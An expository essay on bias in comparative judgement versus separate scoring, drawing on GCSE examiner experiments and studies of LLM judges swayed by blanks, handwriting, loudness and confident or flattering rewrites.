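In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) knew of only one earlier experiment of this kind, by Bramley. He took 40 scripts from a GCSE chemistry paper, an exam for pupils aged about 16, and made two versions of each with the same total mark. One person copied out both versions of a script, so handwriting couldn't affect the comparison. Six examiners ranked the scripts in packs of four, and each pack gave six pairwise comparisons. Every examiner saw both versions of each script in different packs, without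 knowing there were two.

Chambers and Cunningham used a GCSE physical education paper and ten examiners. They made two versions of each of 40 scripts and mixed them with 40 unaltered scripts from the year before. Each examiner saw only one version of each altered script. The mark scheme gave no credit for spelling or neatness.

Each row of the table is based on ten scripts. The scale is in log-odds, so a script that scores 1 higher than another wins about 73% of the comparisons between them.

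| Change to the script | Paper | Rise on the scale | Standard error | Rise in marks out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers instead of blanks | Chemistry | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| More marks from questions central to chemistry | Chemistry | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| More marks from hard questions, fewer from easy ones | Chemistry | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | Chemistry | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
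| Wrong answers instead of blanks | Physical education | 1.04 | 0.39 | 5.2 |
| Handwriting that is easier to read | Physical education | 0.93 | 0.42 | 4.7 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | Physical education | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| Fewer crossings-out and insertions | Physical education | 0.19 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Blanks had the largest effect in both experiments, and they affected choices to a similar degree. A script with wrong answers would be chosen over the same script with blanks instead about 70% of the time in chemistry and 74% in physical education. The effects look very different in marks mainly because one unit on the scale equalled about 2.5 marks in chemistry and 5 in physical education.

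Chambers and Cunningham describe Bramley's result for blanks as not statistically significant, but in his published figures the effect is almost three standard errors from zero. However, the effect varied considerably from script to script, and allowing for this would increase the standard error by about half and make the result borderline. Two of Bramley's examiners said that blanks gave a worse impression than wrong answers, and two suggested the opposite.

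The handwriting result is also borderline (p = 0.054), and the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about nine marks. The data don't rule out effects from crossings-out and spelling either. Fewer crossings-out could add as much as eight marks, and better spelling nearly five. Both experiments found a small gain from better spelling, although Chambers and Cunningham consider the evidence strong that spelling has no effect.

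These results also bear on whether raters penalise a page because it is hard to read or because it looks careless. Chambers and Cunningham chose handwriting that took effort to read, even if it looked stylish, and excluded writing that was messy but easy to read. Crossings-out mostly make a page look careless. Only handwriting had a clear effect, but this is at most weak evidence that difficulty in reading matters more, because the difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

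### No matching test of ordinary marking

Neither experiment had examiners mark the altered scripts one at a time, so neither can show whether comparison made the biases larger or smaller. Chambers and Cunningham cite two British studies in which handwriting had no effect on trained examiners' marks, and find it worrying that it had an effect in comparative judgement. But the British studies used different scripts and subjects from theirs, and the marking experiments that Graham and colleagues combined found an average handwriting gap of 0.76 standard deviations. In comparative judgement of the physical education scripts, the gap was about 0.4 standard deviations of the scripts' places on the scale. It would probably be larger in an ordinary set of scripts, because the scripts in the experiment covered an unusually wide range of marks.

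Under the mark scheme, a blank and a wrong answer both earn zero, so an examiner who marks question by question should give both versions the same total. The bias against blanks must therefore have come from judging whole scripts, though not necessarily from comparing them, since a rater who gave each script a single overall mark might penalise blanks too. One of the physical education examiners remarked that prejudice about handwriting was less obvious when marking everyone's answers to one question than when reading a whole paper.

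The experiment also tested a mixture of comparison and marking. In Leech and Chambers's observations of the same ten examiners at work, nine assessed all or nearly all the questions in each script. Three added up marks, although they had been told not to re-mark, and one of these three never referred to the other scripts in the pack. Another examiner started each pack with a different script because script A otherwise tended to be ranked first, which hints at position bias in people. Raters who chose quickly between two essays might depend more on appearance.

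### Attractive answers that ignore the instructions

Researchers can easily test both formats on the same texts with AI judges. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had judges either compare two answers directly or score each one separately, with the higher-scoring answer counted as the judge's choice. They used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 trick pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human choice.

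| Judge | Trick pairs, one at a time | Trick pairs, side by side | Ordinary pairs, one at a time | Ordinary pairs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

All four judges did worse on the trick pairs and better on the ordinary ones when judging side by side than when judging one at a time. GPT-4o's drop on the trick pairs was only six fewer correct out of 319, so it may be chance. The better judges dropped least, which suggests that this weakness of side-by-side judging may matter less for current models, though this study can't test that.

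Part of side-by-side judging's advantage on ordinary pairs comes from ties, because whole-number scores often can't separate two answers. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried another 358 pairs, each with a winner, and averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, to get finer ones. Side-by-side judging still did better, by about 4 to 12 percentage points.

The judges often identified the flaw that should have decided the verdict but still chose the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues asked for an explanation before each side-by-side choice and read 100 explanations that preceded a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the answer it then chose.

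### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily a change of style reverses a verdict. A judge first chose between two MT-Bench answers. Another model, instructed not to change the facts, then rewrote the losing answer in a confident, wordy or flattering style, and the judge chose again. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

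The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judges compared the answers side by side, but only 9% when they scored each one separately. Position bias can't explain the difference, because the side-by-side judges saw every pair in both orders. Rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a confident style also moved them well up a ranking, though they rose less when answers were scored separately.

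The three styles had almost the same effect. Side by side, the averages were 35.5% for confident answers, 35.2% for wordy ones and 34.9% for flattering ones. It would be surprising if the judges liked three such different styles equally. Perhaps any rewrite by a capable model makes an answer read better, in which case some of the reversals would be justified. A neutral rewrite could have tested this, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report one.

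The two figures also depend on how each format handles answers of nearly equal quality. A judge that scores in whole points prefers one answer only if it leads by at least a point, so the rewritten answer has to gain at least two points to win, one to tie and one to lead. In a side-by-side comparison, even a very slight preference decides the result, and a slight change can reverse it.

### How appearance decides a forced choice

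Suppose an AI judge forms an exact impression of each essay, adds 0.3 points if the essay is attractively presented, and then rounds the total to a whole number.

| Essay | Quality | Bonus for appearance | Impression | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 | 5 |
| B, attractive | 4.9 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 5 |

The essays tie when the judge scores them separately, but when it has to choose between them, it picks B, the worse essay. The bias is the same in both formats, but rounding hides it in the scores. If A were worth 6.0, it would win in both formats, so appearance decides the choice only when the essays are close in quality.

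Rounding leaves the bias in place across a whole pile of essays. If their quality is spread evenly between whole numbers, the 0.3-point bonus lifts 30% of the attractive essays by a full point and leaves the rest unchanged, so they still gain 0.3 points on average. Rounding also hides real differences in quality, since an essay 0.3 points better would often get the same score.

AI judges rarely call a tie in a side-by-side comparison, even when ties are allowed. In another of Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, both answers followed all three formatting instructions and differed only in style. The prompt told the judges to assess only how well the answers followed the instructions, so a tie was the correct verdict. The judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. Separate scoring was more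 accurate here. But an answer that follows every instruction should get the maximum score of 7, so a judge that favored a confident style could not have scored it any higher.

### Less biased or only less sensitive?

Separate scores also miss many real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored the answers separately and 3.9% when it compared them. The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the dataset's reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it chose the favoured one 78.5% of the time. A finer scale helps only if the judge uses it, and GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100.

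This casts doubt on Yagubyan's conclusion that a forced choice can amplify weak or nonexistent differences. The two judges' choices were often almost unanimous, yet their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The differences could also be real but too small to show in the scores, particularly as both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10. Nobody had established which answers were better, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

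Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, asked AI judges to assess the quality of recorded speech and made some clips six decibels louder without changing anything else. All five judges that compared clips preferred the louder one, on average 58% of the time (counting a tie as half). One of them, SQ-LLM, gave the loud and quiet clips identical scores when it heard them separately, so separate scoring hid its bias. Human listeners preferred the louder clip 61% of the time on average, but they only compared clips, so this study also lacks a human test of separate scoring.

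Other results suggest that separate scoring can really reduce bias. Tripathi and colleagues also compared an answer that followed all the instructions with one that broke one to three of them. Judges generally identified the better answer in both formats, so the separate scores were sensitive enough to detect a broken instruction. When the worse answer was rewritten in a confident style, side-by-side accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

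GPT-4o-mini's results on the trick pairs also suggest that separate scoring reduced bias. If separate scoring had only made the model less sensitive, its accuracy should usually have moved towards 50%, the result of guessing, but it rose from 68% to 78%. This could still happen without any reduction in bias if the pairs that misled the model were also those where its preference was weakest. GPT-3.5's improvement from 36% to 52% is less impressive, because it went from being misled to doing little better than guessing.

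Both findings come from tasks in which the judge could check whether an answer followed instructions. Essays offer less to check, and Jadhav and colleagues' judges marked down informal essays even though they scored each one separately. The human evidence on blanks is similar, since a mark scheme that gives zero for both blanks and wrong answers prevents that bias. Definite criteria may therefore reduce the influence of irrelevant features more than judging one text at a time does.

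A direct test would measure how much better a plain text must be to tie with an attractive one in each format. In the example above, it must be 0.3 points better in both, so separate scoring is less sensitive but no less biased. If the plain text needed a smaller lead when a real judge scored texts separately, that judge would be less biased in that format. Examiners could take the same test by ranking one set of altered scripts and giving each script in another set a single overall mark.

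### Analysing each text before comparing

PRePair, a method proposed by Jeong and colleagues, combines the two formats. The judge first analyses each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. It then receives both answers with their analyses and chooses the better answer.

On the trick pairs, this raised the accuracy of side-by-side judging from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 gained about three points and GPT-4o almost nothing. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 were each about three points less accurate than with plain side-by-side judging, but all four judges were still more accurate than with separate scores.

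The improvement seems to depend on keeping the answers apart during the analysis. When GPT-3.5 wrote the same kind of analyses with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 37.6%. Seeing both answers made no difference for GPT-4o. Separate analyses add little computation when many texts need comparing, because the judge can reuse each one. Fifty essays need 50 analyses, which cover all 1,225 possible pairs.

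A rater could do the same by writing a comment on each script before comparing them. None of these studies tested this, but most of the physical education examiners already assessed each script question by question before ranking the scripts. Blank answers still counted against a script, so the method might not remove that bias in people.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found conflicts between a judge's scores and its choices in every model it tested, particularly on harder questions. In *TrustJudge* (2025), replacing a 5-point scale with a 100-point one reduced such conflicts by up to about five percentage points. *FairJudge* (2026) describes training that rewards a judge when its scores and choices agree. A judge could still be unfair if it favoured the attractive text in both formats, but *FairJudge* also trains the judge to resist irrelevant changes to the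 texts.

Chambers and Cunningham recommend that examiners practise comparing whole scripts, with feedback and discussion. They are more cautious about warning examiners of specific biases, because some examiners might overcompensate. They also suggest leaving out scripts with many blanks or handwriting that is hard to read, or checking that the chosen scripts are typical of others with the same mark. An exam board can select scripts this way when it needs only a sample to set grade boundaries. When comparative judgement replaces marking, every pupil's script has to be judged, so the hard-to-read ones can't be left out.
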